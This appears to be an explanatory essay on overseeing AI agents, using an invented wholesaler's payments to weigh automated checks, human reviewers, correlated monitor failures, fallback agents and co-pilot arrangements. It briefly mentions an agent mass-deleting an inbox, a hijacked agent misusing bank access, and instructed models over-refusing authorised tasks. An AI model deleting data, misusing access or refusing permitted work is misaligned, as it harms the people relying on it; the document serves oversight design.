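A deterministic check can catch some errors without a person or a model. It is a program that always gives the same answer for the same input, such as one that rejects a payment if the company has already paid that invoice number. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) measured how much such checks can catch in commands and code edits.

For commands, a program checked whether the syntax was valid, whether the named tool existed, and whether the tool accepted the options given. Althoubi tested the program on 9,930 commands, of which 1,986 were valid. It caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. Checking a command typically took under 3 milliseconds. All the false alarms came from the check on options, which relies on each tool's help text, which is sometimes incomplete.

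The other two checks raised no false alarms and caught half of the invalid commands. Althoubi had built the test so that exactly half of the errors were of those two types, so the share caught could differ for real agents, which may make a different mix of mistakes. Still, the result suggests blocking a command when the syntax is broken or the tool doesn't exist, and only warning when an option looks wrong.

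The edits show why an approved action needs to identify its target clearly. An agent can describe an edit by position ("replace lines 40 to 52") or by quoting the text to replace. When Althoubi shifted the file by one line, edits by line number damaged 99.1% of files without an error message. Edits that quoted the exact text never changed the wrong place, but they succeeded in only 17.6% of the disturbed cases and failed safely in the rest. Similarly, if a bookkeeper approves "the third invoice on the list" instead of an invoice number, and a new invoice arrives before the payment runs, the agent may pay the wrong supplier.

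These checks can't show whether an action is a good idea. Althoubi's program would accept a correctly formed command to delete the wrong folder, and each deletion in Yue's inbox was presumably valid too. A cap of, say, ten deletions an hour without approval would have limited that damage, because it requires only counting actions, not understanding them.

Automated checks on payments have similar limits. European account numbers contain check digits, so a program can reject nearly every mistyped number, but a fraudster's real account passes. Comparing the number with the one the supplier used last time would catch the fraudster, but it would also stop the payment when an honest supplier has changed banks, and someone would then have to call the supplier to confirm the change.

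## Working out the error rate of an agent and its overseer

Calling a supplier who has changed banks takes a few minutes, and most calls would only confirm an honest change. Whether such a check is worth making depends on how often payments are bad, how much a bad one costs, and how good the checker is.

An invented American wholesaler can show how these fit together. Its agent proposes 1,000 payments a week, about as many as the kitchenware company makes in a year. The wholesaler's figures are all illustrative, though a few resemble experimental results.

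### When a review pays

The calculation needs six quantities:

- *p*, the chance that a proposed payment is harmful
- *m*, the reviewer's miss rate
- *f*, the reviewer's false block rate
- *L*, the loss from a harmful payment
- *B*, the value lost when the reviewer blocks a good payment
- *c*, the cost of one review

Without a review, the company loses *pL* per payment on average. With a review, it still loses *pmL* on the harmful payments that the reviewer misses. It also loses (1 − *p*)*fB* on the good payments that the reviewer blocks, and it spends *c* every time. Review pays if these three costs add up to less than *pL*, which rearranges to:

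*p*(1 − *m*)*L* > (1 − *p*)*fB* + *c*

The left side is the loss that the review prevents, and the right side is what the review costs.

Suppose 1% of the agent's payments are bad. The reviewer blocks 3% of the good ones, which costs $20 each in delay and extra handling, and each review costs $1 in working time. The reviewer catches 13.6% of the bad payments, the same share of dangerous commands that paid testers caught in an experiment reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The right side is 0.99 × 0.03 × $20 + $1, or about $1.59, and the left side is 0.01 × 0.136 × *L*. The two sides are equal when *L* is about $1,170.

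If a bad payment means losing the whole amount, even this poor reviewer is worth having for a $10,000 payment, because a review prevents an average loss of $13.60. For a $1,000 payment, it prevents an average loss of only $1.36, which is less than the review costs.

The break-even loss depends heavily on how often the agent makes bad payments. If only 0.1% of its payments were bad, the break-even loss for the same reviewer would be about $11,760, so each review is less worthwhile when the agent is more reliable. If 5% of payments to new bank accounts were bad, the break-even loss for reviewing those would be about $230.

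False blocks matter too. In tests of coding agents, *Shall We Approve?* (2026) paired dangerous tasks with safe twins. One automated approver blocked the corresponding command in 61.8% of the safe twins. At that false block rate, a reviewer who never missed a bad payment would break even at about $1,320, which is worse than the poor reviewer above. Ordinary payments should cause fewer false alarms than tasks chosen to resemble dangerous ones. When the approver also received a report of the command's effects, it blocked 84.3% of the dangerous commands and only 1.0% of the safe ones. Another system, TS-Guard, blocked 8.8% of each, so its decisions did not help distinguish dangerous commands from safe ones.

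### When it is better to forbid the action

The inequality compares review with letting every payment through, but the wholesaler could also forbid the agent to make some payments at all. If blocking a good payment really costs only $20, forbidding costs $19.80 per payment on average. Sending $10,000 payments through the poor reviewer costs about $88 each, nearly all of it from bad payments that the reviewer misses. Review is therefore the best of the three options only within a range of losses:

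| Reviewer | Review beats no review above | Forbidding beats review above |
|---|---|---|
| Person who catches 13.6%, blocks 3% of good payments, costs $1 | $1,170 | $2,110 |
| Person who catches 50%, blocks 3%, costs $1 | $320 | $3,640 |
| Automated check that catches 89%, blocks 0.4%, costs 1 cent | $10 | $17,900 |

The upper limits assume that someone can skip the payment or make it safely by another route for $20. If that route is a person who gets 2% of payments wrong, their mistakes would add $200 to the average cost of a $10,000 payment, and forbidding would no longer be the cheaper choice.

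Doctors face the same three options with medical tests. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test only in between. Here, blocking a payment corresponds to treatment. In *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (2025), Böttcher and Felder trace the underlying calculation to Peirce, who worked out the average profit from predicting tornadoes in 1884.

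### Horvitz's rule for interrupting a user

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied similar reasoning to software that might interrupt its user. A test system called LookOut read each email the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in a draft appointment without asking.

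Horvitz's rule is to pick the option with the highest expected value. Each option has one value if the user wants the help and another if not, and the probability determines how much weight each gets. With these illustrative values, for example:

| Option | User wants the help | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.5 | 0.9 |

At a probability of 60%, acting is worth 0.60, asking 0.82 and doing nothing 0.66, so LookOut should ask. Asking is the best option between 33% and 87.5%. LookOut should do nothing below that range and act above it.

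These thresholds change with the situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is absorbed in another task, so the software should be surer before it acts. Needless questions are also more annoying then. If the value of a needless question fell from 0.7 to 0.5, LookOut should ask only when it is between 50% and 83% sure that the user wants the action. Users could set the values themselves or, more simply, the two thresholds.

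Horvitz's rule works well for questions about what the user wants, because the user knows the answer. But a bookkeeper who has to approve a payment may not know whether the invoice is genuine, so the review inequality needs *m* and *f*, which are not separate terms in Horvitz's rule.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Should Users Check?* that Horvitz's rule also covers only one decision at a time. In a longer task, an early mistake can spoil everything after it. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps without a mistake only about 35% of the time. If the user checks only at the end, they must search the whole history for the first error, and the agent must redo every step from there.

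Zhou and colleagues' method estimates the time the user would spend checking, finding errors, correcting them and waiting for the agent to redo its work. It works backwards from the last step to choose the checkpoints that minimise the total. In a test with 48 people and simulated agents, these checkpoints reduced the average completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end. They reduced it by about 29% when the error came early, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

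Six of each person's seven trials contained an error, so the method would probably save less time with a reliable agent. It also considers only time, so it would let an agent send an unrecoverable payment between checkpoints. Such payments need their own approval rule, wherever they come in the task.

### The three roles on 1,000 payments

Suppose the wholesaler's agent gets 1% of payments wrong and a person who makes payments by hand gets 2% wrong. A person who reviews the agent's payments catches half of the bad ones and blocks 3% of the good ones. An automated check misses 11% of the bad ones and blocks 0.4% of the good ones. In a week of 1,000 payments, each arrangement would then give roughly these results:

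| Arrangement | Bad payments that go out | Good payments stopped | Work for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with no checks | 10 | 0 | None |
| Agent as co-pilot | 5 | 30 | Reviews 1,000 |
| Agent as default, with an automated check | 1 | 4 | Looks at 13 |
| Agent as fallback, covering 50 payments | 20 | 0 | Makes 950 |

The fallback arrangement does badly because the person makes 19 of the errors. If the person got only 0.5% of payments wrong, about 5 bad payments would go out, the same as with the co-pilot. To choose a role for an agent, the company therefore needs to know both the agent's error rate and how often its staff make mistakes in the same work.

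The result for the default role depends on what happens to the 13 payments that the automated check stops, of which about 9 are bad. If a person reviewed them and mistakenly released half of the bad ones, between 5 and 6 bad payments would go out in total, slightly more than with the co-pilot. The person might do better, because most of these payments are bad, while only 1 in 100 of the payments that a co-pilot's reviewer sees is bad.

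Counting errors also treats them all as equally serious, though one forged invoice for $50,000 could cost more than 19 duplicate payments that suppliers refund. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) avoids this by comparing people and automation on expected value, calculated from each one's misses and false alarms, the value of right and wrong decisions, and how common failures are. If every bad payment costs the wholesaler $1,000, the arrangement with the human reviewer costs about $6,600 a week, including false blocks and working time. The automated check costs about $1,190 if its blocks stand.

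### Two checks in a row

The wholesaler could also have a person review every payment that the automated check lets through. If the check misses 11% of bad payments and the person misses 50%, multiplying the two suggests that 5.5% get past both, or about one bad payment every two weeks.

Multiplying the two miss rates is correct only if the mistakes are independent, meaning that the person is just as likely to catch a bad payment that the check missed as one that it stopped. But a forged invoice with the right logo, a plausible amount and a real order number may fool both for the same reason. If the person misses everything that the check misses, the second review stops no additional bad payments. According to *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), two overseers can't both be wrong more often than the better one is alone, and the rate can't fall below the product of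 their error rates unless they tend to err on different cases. The wholesaler's combined miss rate would therefore probably lie between 5.5% and 11%.

AI reviewers often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges was worth about two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) compared two detectors of AI-written text from the same developer. One missed 36% of the texts that the other had missed, but only 4% of those that the other had caught.

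A weakness shared by two checks sets a minimum for their combined miss rate. Suppose each check misses 10% of bad payments. If they were independent, together they would miss 1%. But if a shared flaw makes both miss the same 5% of bad payments, together they miss at least 5%, and adding a third check with the same flaw can't lower that. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) therefore favours one reviewer built from different components over any number built from the same ones, once shared flaws account for more than one percentage point of the miss rate. Reviewers with no components in common can still miss the same hard cases.

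People and automated checks can also miss the same dangers. In the experiment behind the 13.6% figure, the automated check missed 116 of 1,053 dangerous commands, and people caught only 6 of those. They would have caught about 16 if the mistakes had been independent. A second check is likely to add more if it uses different evidence. For example, calling the supplier on a number already in the wholesaler's records can expose a forged invoice that looks perfect on screen.

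### What a high approval rate shows

A reviewer's approval rate is (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) + *pm*, the good payments that the reviewer lets through plus the bad ones that the reviewer misses. If 1% of payments are bad, very different reviewers have similar rates:

| Reviewer | Bad payments caught | Good payments blocked | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Careful but overcautious | 100% | 3% | 96.0% |
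| Poor | 13.6% | 3% | 96.9% |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The perfect reviewer approves more payments than the poor one, so a high approval rate alone isn't evidence of careless review. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many click through by reflex. They may well do so, and the low catch rate in the experiment supports that conclusion. Anthropic adds that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, but this doesn't show that they review commands carelessly, since plans may need changes more often than single commands do.

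A low approval rate isn't good evidence of care either. Someone who rejected 10% of payments at random would approve 90% and catch only 10% of the bad ones. Planting bad payments, as described earlier, measures the miss rate directly.

### Estimating the inputs

Even planted tests need many cases. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, calculates that a company would need about 2,995 independent cases without an error to be 95% confident that an error rate is below 0.1%. By the same calculation, a reviewer who catches all 20 planted payments could still have a miss rate of nearly 14%. Invoices from one supplier tend to look alike, so they provide less evidence than the same number from different suppliers.

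Estimating *p* separately for each payment is harder still. If the reviewer never errs, the inequality reduces to *p* > *c*/*L*, a rule that *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) describes as the standard cost-loss model. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, applied a version of the rule to predictions of whether river water would be too warm for salmon. They set the loss from a missed warm day at 100 times the cost of a review, so a "safe" prediction needed review once its chance of being wrong passed 1%.

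Yu and colleagues trained a separate model to estimate that chance. It ranked the risky predictions slightly better than the original model's own confidence did, but following it led to higher losses, at 0.567 review-equivalents a day against 0.416. It had only 1,195 examples for learning risks close to 1%, and it sent 44% of days for review, compared with 31%. A company that wants to score the risk of every payment could have the same problem. Rules based on the amount and on whether the account is new may work about as well.

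### When more requests make reviews worse

The inequality treats *c* and *m* as fixed, but both can rise as requests accumulate. *Queue & AI* (2026) models the effect on cost. Time spent on one review delays everything else waiting for the reviewer, so the longer the queue, the riskier a request must be to justify a review. If the delay raised the wholesaler's cost per review from $1 to $5, the poor reviewer's break-even loss would rise from $1,170 to about $4,110.

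The miss rate can rise because people become less attentive after many similar prompts. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of reviews, the reviewer's capacity. Each review beyond that lowers reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 50 reviews and a set of 125 agent actions, the safest policy sent 72% of the actions to the reviewer and let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when every action was sent.

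Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue and was not measured in real people. About two-thirds of the simulated actions were dangerous, a far higher share than an ordinary reviewer would see. But the simulation shows a problem with applying the inequality to one payment at a time, because each review can look worthwhile by itself while making all the others less reliable.

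Suppose the wholesaler's reviewer would catch half of the bad payments in a batch of 100, but 13.6% in a batch of 1,000. If the 100 riskiest payments include 6 of the week's 10 bad ones, reviewing only those 100 would catch 3 bad payments. Reviewing all 1,000 would catch 1 or 2 and take ten times as long.

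## The agent as fallback

A fallback agent needs few reviews, because it acts only when the person it backs up does not. That makes it look like the safest of the three roles. The argument for it has three premises:

1. The agent acts rarely.
2. When it acts, the alternative is that nobody does.
3. The rest of the time, its presence makes no difference.

If all three are true, the agent adds protection and exposes the company to few of its mistakes.

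How often a fallback agent acts depends on what triggers it. An agent that covers for the bookkeeper during her holiday is active only between set dates, but one triggered "when she is overloaded" could be active throughout December.

The second premise helps only if doing nothing is worse than what the agent would do. Suppose paying the kitchenware company's 4,200-euro invoice late costs 60 euros in fees and goodwill. If 0.5% of payments to a known account are bad, paying loses 21 euros on average and waiting loses about 60, so the agent should pay. If the supplier's bank details have just changed and 5% of such payments are bad, paying loses 210 euros on average and waiting loses 57, so the agent should wait.

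The third premise is doubtful for software. An agent that may have to pay an invoice on any day needs access to the bank account every day, and an attacker who hijacks it can use that access even while the bookkeeper is at her desk. Staff may also take less care once they know that the agent will step in.

The best evidence on these premises comes from older machines that act when a driver or pilot does not.

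### Emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking applies a car's brakes when a crash is imminent and the driver hasn't reacted enough. PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states. Its report *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) found that cars with the system ran into the vehicle ahead 49.1% less often. The reduction was 55.3% for crashes with moderate or worse injuries and 41.8% for those with serious or fatal injuries.

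The crash reports don't show how far each car had driven, so PARTS compared how often cars hit the one in front with how often they were hit from behind. How often a car is hit from behind should depend on its time on the road and not on its own emergency braking. If cars without emergency braking hit the car ahead 100 times for every 100 times they are hit from behind, and cars with it do so 51 times, the reduction is 49%.

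This comparison would make the system look better than it is if needless braking caused other drivers to hit equipped cars from behind more often. The distortion is probably small, because NHTSA's *PARTS* reports a 50% reduction using mileage and 48% using the crash-based method. But neither figure counts needless braking that ends without a crash.

Drivers may also account for some of the benefit, since every car with emergency braking in the study also had a collision warning, and some drivers presumably braked when they heard it. A version of the system designed to detect pedestrians and cyclists reduced crashes with them by only 8.5%, so success at one fallback task doesn't guarantee success at a similar one.

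### Pulling up a fighter jet

According to AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, 75% of pilot deaths in the F-16 fighter occur when a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground. These crashes happen when pilots lose consciousness in tight turns, lose track of which way is up, or concentrate too hard on a target. Engineers first tried warnings, but Air Force Magazine reports that the F-16 received six warning systems and its accident rate did not change. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, and conscious pilots ignored or switched off systems that warned too early.

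The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the Air Force began installing in 2014, takes control from the pilot when a crash is imminent. It locates the aircraft on a digital terrain map and predicts the path an emergency pull-up would follow. When that path is about to touch the terrain, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot.

*Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) describes the three rules behind the design: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. A NASA presentation lists them in that order of priority. Under the first rule, the system may manoeuvre only if it is reasonably certain not to make the situation worse.

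The engineers had pilots fly towards terrain and pull up at the limit of their comfort, to find out when a takeover would impede them. The pilots pulled up about 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a hard pull-up would still clear the ground. According to Air Force Magazine, the system takes over later, when between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds of reaction time remain. By then a pilot could no longer recover the aircraft unaided, so the system hardly ever interferes with a pilot who is about to act.

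Jaros (2016), in *In the Seat With AGCAS*, describes a student pilot who lost consciousness at 17,000 feet. The instructor radioed twice for the student to recover, and was making a third call when AGCAS pulled the jet out of a supersonic dive at 8,760 feet. *Auto GCAS*, a page from the F-16's maker, Lockheed Martin, credits the system with saving 13 pilots in 12 incidents. These counts have no comparison group, but in a case like the student's, the jet would almost certainly have crashed without the system.

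False activations seem to be rare on the F-16. A pilot from a test squadron told Jaros that the squadron had three needless pull-ups in 1,000 flight hours, though this is one pilot's account. A version for small aircraft had far more. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) found that this version prevented 98.5% of crashes in more than 60,000 simulated conditions. But when run on recordings of more than 8,000 real flights, it would have taken over needlessly in more than 30% of them, or roughly 800 flights per 1,000 hours. These false activations were especially common near airports, where aircraft descend towards the ground on purpose.

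Engineers therefore have to tune a fallback's trigger to its setting if it is to act only rarely. A company could get this wrong by moving an agent that works well as a fallback in one department to another without changing it.

### When the person hasn't failed

A fallback can cause harm when it is triggered wrongly, as happened on the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft's MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pitched too steeply into the oncoming air. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, false readings activated it. The pilots repeatedly brought the nose back up and MCAS pushed it down again, until they lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

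MCAS intervened as if the pilots had let the aircraft get into a dangerous position, though it was not designed to replace absent pilots. The aircraft was not in such a position, and without the intervention two people would have been flying it. The second premise had therefore failed, and the software could not detect this from a single sensor. Boeing's revised version compares two sensors and acts only once per event.

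Ground-collision systems handle bad data differently. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a guide to an open-source version, explains that the system switches itself off if it can't verify its orientation sensors. This gives up some protection so that the system doesn't fly a healthy aircraft into the ground. On the F-16, the pilot can also end a recovery at any time, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*. But in early tests described by NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre, a pilot who overrode the system for 0.3 seconds could lose hundreds of feet of altitude.

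An office agent can misread a person in the same way. Suppose the bookkeeper leaves an invoice unpaid because she suspects it is forged. An agent that assumes she has neglected every invoice still unpaid on its due date would pay the fraudster. Before paying, the agent should need a second sign that she is away, such as an entry in the leave calendar, and she should be able to mark an invoice as deliberately on hold.

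### Hard cases, careless people and rare use

A fallback agent tends to take over at a bad time, even when its trigger is correct. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) examined 495,253 crashes in which a car hit the one in front. Cars with emergency braking were overrepresented in the crashes on wintry roads, on curves and with older drivers. This doesn't directly measure effectiveness, but the 2025 study also found smaller reductions for older drivers and on poor road surfaces. An office agent could also lack context. For example, the bookkeeper might fall ill the day after she agreed by phone to withhold half of a payment, with no record of the call in the files.

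The argument that weak protection is better than none is fair for braking, since a car that brakes too late on ice usually hits at a lower speed than one that doesn't brake. It is a poor argument for payments, because money sent to the wrong account is worse than money sent late. The ground-collision system's job is easier than the agent's in one respect, since its map and sensors contain most of the information it needs.

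For cars, the PARTS data better address the worry that people will become careless. PARTS measured crashes among real drivers, so the 49.1% already includes any extra rear-end crashes that complacency caused. Fighter pilots have little reason to rely on a system that waits until the last second and then pulls five times the force of gravity. But a bookkeeper could comfortably rely on an agent that quietly pays every invoice she forgets. The company could notify her of each of these payments and count them, because a count that keeps rising means the agent is becoming the default.

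A fallback also gets little practice. By the calculation used earlier for planted payments, an agent that has covered 50 payments without a mistake could still have an error rate of almost 6%, so it should also be tested outside real emergencies. The Air Force's laboratory and NASA flew 103 test flights before handing their system over to the offices that run the fighter programmes, according to Air Force Magazine. The kitchenware company could copy Hook and colleagues' cheaper method by running the agent on last year's 1,000 sound invoices with the payment tool disconnected. If it handled all of them correctly, its error rate on similar invoices would probably be below 0.3%. The test should also include forged invoices, duplicates and disputed deliveries, because results on ordinary invoices are weak evidence of how a fallback will handle the cases in which it is most likely to go wrong.

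### Nobody to ask

Approval is harder to get when the agent is a fallback, because the agent starts work when the bookkeeper is missing and she is the person who would approve its actions. A permission prompt would wait on her screen until she came back. So either someone grants the agent authority in advance, or the agent takes only holding actions, or it refuses to act until someone answers.

Refusal has had a bad name among developers. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that common tests of agents reward finished tasks, so an agent that guesses a missing detail correctly can score as well as one that checked. They propose "informed abstention", in which the agent blocks its own next action, names what is missing and takes a specific step to resolve it. They distinguish three gaps, which look different when the bookkeeper is away:

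| What is missing | What the agent should do | With the bookkeeper away |
|---|---|---|
| Information, such as which of two orders an invoice covers | Ask for exactly that | The supplier may know |
| Confirmation, such as whether an earlier payment went through | Make one limited check, then hand over to a person if it is still unclear | The agent can still make the check |
| Authority for a binding or high-impact action | State the consequences and ask for explicit approval | She can't give it |

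The idea was tested on seven models, all older than today's best, in simulated staff-management and computer-operations tasks. In 120 hazardous scenarios something necessary was missing, and in 24 authorised scenarios the user had supplied it. Without special instructions, the models stopped in 51% to 80% of the hazardous scenarios. Written instructions to pause raised that share for every model but made some models nearly useless. GPT-4o, for example, went from completing 79% of the authorised scenarios to 4%.

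A check in the harness worked better, stopping 87.5% to 91% of the hazardous scenarios while the agents completed 75% to 92% of the authorised ones. The completion rates are imprecise because a single scenario changes them by about four percentage points. They also matter more for a fallback than for other roles. The bookkeeper can release a wrongly stopped payment in a minute when she is at work, but during her holiday it may wait two weeks.

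Abstention therefore works only if the agent can refer the question to somebody else with authority, or if waiting does little harm. When neither is true, a holding action may help. This is an easily reversed step that stops things getting worse and leaves the real decision open. Emergency braking stops the car without choosing a new route, and the ground-collision system pulls the jet up without continuing the mission. Both come close to this model, although hard braking can't be undone.

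Before leaving, a user can approve particular payments or give the agent general authority. General authority covers more, but approving particular payments is safer because a general rule also covers cases that nobody foresaw. In Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's test, explicit approval from earlier in the conversation counted as authority, so approval doesn't have to come at the moment of action.

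### Two weeks without the bookkeeper

Before her holiday, the kitchenware company's bookkeeper could approve a list of the bills she expects, with the supplier, account number, maximum amount and due date for each. The owner, who reads messages once a day, could decide anything urgent that the list doesn't cover. The agent's work might then look like this:

| What happens | What the agent does | Why |
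|---|---|---|
| The expected 4,200-euro invoice arrives and matches the list | Pays it | She approved this payment in advance |
| The same invoice arrives with new bank details | Doesn't pay, and asks the owner to call the supplier on a known number | A payment to a fraudster may be unrecoverable, and a delay costs about 60 euros |
| The website shows a 90-euro pan at 9 euros | Takes the page down and tells the owner | Each sale loses money, and anyone can restore the page |
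| A customer demands a 900-euro refund | Confirms receipt and gives the date of her return | Two weeks' delay does limited harm |
| A supplier offers a discount for a large order within 24 hours | Asks the owner, and lets the offer lapse if no answer comes | Nobody authorised the purchase, and the company loses only a discount |

Holding actions need limits too. If the agent took down every page with an unusual price, it could close the shop during a sale. The company might therefore let it remove two pages before it has to wait for the owner. A message confirming receipt of a refund request shouldn't promise the refund.

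The bookkeeper should start the arrangement herself and set it to end on the day she returns. If she suddenly falls ill, the owner can start it, but without her list the agent should begin with holding actions only. The agent should stop paying invoices before she starts work again, or both of them could pay the same one. She then needs a list of what the agent did, so that she can reverse mistakes while there is still time, and a list of what it left for her.

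## The agent as co-pilot

When the bookkeeper returns from her holiday, the agent can go back to being her co-pilot. They share the work, and she decides each consequential step.

### Advice and approval

The co-pilot role has two forms, which people often confuse. In the first, the agent advises and the person acts. For example, the agent tells a bookkeeper that a 4,200-euro invoice matches its order, and she logs in to the bank and makes the transfer herself. In the second, the agent prepares the transfer and makes it after she approves.

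Both forms leave the decision to her, but they have different risks. An advising agent needs no access to the bank account, so an attacker who hijacks it can mislead the bookkeeper but can't move money. She also enters the payment details herself, and may notice that the account number differs from the one the bank has saved for that supplier, but this takes her longer and she may mistype something. If she instead approves a payment the agent has prepared, one click commits the company to everything in the request, including anything the prompt didn't show her.

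Finer distinctions are hard to use in practice. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) piloted a survey built on the five user roles from operator to observer. Participants found the options difficult to interpret, so the researchers switched to a simple five-point scale. The difference between advice and approval is still worth keeping, because people who check an agent's work carefully may not check its actions as carefully. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review.

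In most experiments on people working with AI, the AI gives advice, so the results are better evidence about how people use an AI's judgment than about how they answer permission prompts.

### Two judges with different weaknesses

The safety argument for a co-pilot is that a bad action has to get past both the agent and a human, who have different weaknesses and can catch each other's errors. For example, the agent can compare every line of an invoice with the order without a lapse in attention, and the bookkeeper may remember that half of the delivery arrived broken.

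Medicine offers good evidence that such pairs can work. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study in which people and AI models made more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people and AI were more accurate than people or AI alone, because the two made systematically different errors that cancelled out.

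Those groups pooled the diagnoses of several judges, but with a co-pilot, one person usually sees the AI's answer and then decides. She has to recognise in each case whether she or the AI is right, and reading the AI's answer may already have changed her opinion.

### Does the pair beat the better of the two?

A company that adds a co-pilot can test whether the person and the AI together do better than the person alone, or better than either one alone. The second test is harder to pass, and it is the relevant one if the company could let the better of the two do the job alone.

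*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) applied both tests to 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, which gave 370 comparisons. It reports each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

The same team published an update in October 2026, *AutoAnalysis*, which covers only generative AI and draws on 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. The average results are similar:

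| Comparison | 2024 review | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

On average, AI helped people do better, but the pair did worse than its stronger member would have done alone. The update gives little support to the hope that this was changing. That hope had some basis in the 2024 review, which, as *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, points out, found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023.

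The second row of the table is less certain than the first. Only 171 of the update's 1,955 comparisons measured the AI alone, and those experiments may be unusual. Both reviews picked the "better of the two" from the observed scores, which makes the pair look slightly worse than it is because luck will sometimes have raised the higher score. AI agents did the searching and data extraction for the update, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage.

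The averages also hide a large difference. In the 2024 review, pairs beat both members when the person was better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but fell short of the AI when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). One team's experiments show how this happens. The AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
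| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. People who are barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews often overrule the AI when it is right.

The kind of task mattered too. Pairs performed worse when they had to choose among fixed options (*g* = −0.27), and approving or refusing a payment is that kind of choice. They did better at creating content such as text or images, though the gain (*g* = 0.19) was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The update found better results when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it suggests having the agent match the invoices and the bookkeeper phone the suppliers, rather than both judging every invoice.

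Vaccaro and colleagues note that a human check can be worth having, even if it lowers average accuracy, when it prevents rare errors with very serious consequences.

### Talking to the co-pilot

How a person and an AI work together may matter as much as how good each of them is alone. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed how 667 people answered questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with an AI model. Alone, people got 55.5% right. Talking to GPT-4o raised their performance by about 24 percentage points, above the 71% that the model scored alone. A weaker model, which scored 39% alone, still raised people's performance by about 16 points. People also improved on questions that the AI couldn't solve alone, so they were not just copying its answers.

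The same researchers then analysed data from 1,621 people who had received fixed advice with an explanation but couldn't reply to it. Correct advice helped them, but on every item where the advice was wrong, they did worse than people working alone.

A permission prompt with only "yes" and "no" resembles the fixed advice, while a bookkeeper who can ask "which order did you match this to?" has something closer to the conversation. The two sets of data came from different questions and different AI systems, so dialogue may not explain the whole difference. The questions also had a correct answer that a person could reason towards, whereas conversation would not reveal that an invoice is forged if neither the agent nor the bookkeeper has the evidence.

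### When the overseer doesn't correct the AI

The safety argument also assumes that the person will use her chance to correct the agent. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this assumption with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

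The researchers first had 528 members of the public do timed sums and play a game that measured whether they would repay a loan. They used the results to build two AI advisers. The "generic" adviser took gender and nationality into account and strongly favoured men, while the "fair" adviser ignored both characteristics. Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, with the help of one adviser or none, and earned money according to how a chosen applicant had performed. The researchers told those with the generic adviser that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

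The professionals followed the discriminatory advice as readily as the fair advice. Without AI, they somewhat favoured women. With the fair adviser this preference disappeared, and with the generic one they favoured men. The fair adviser did not reduce bias based on nationality.

But they didn't follow either adviser closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Their reluctance presumably weakened the effect of the generic adviser's discrimination, but it also weakened the fair adviser's benefits. They overrode the AI partly to suit their own preferences, which influenced their choices as much with an adviser as without one.

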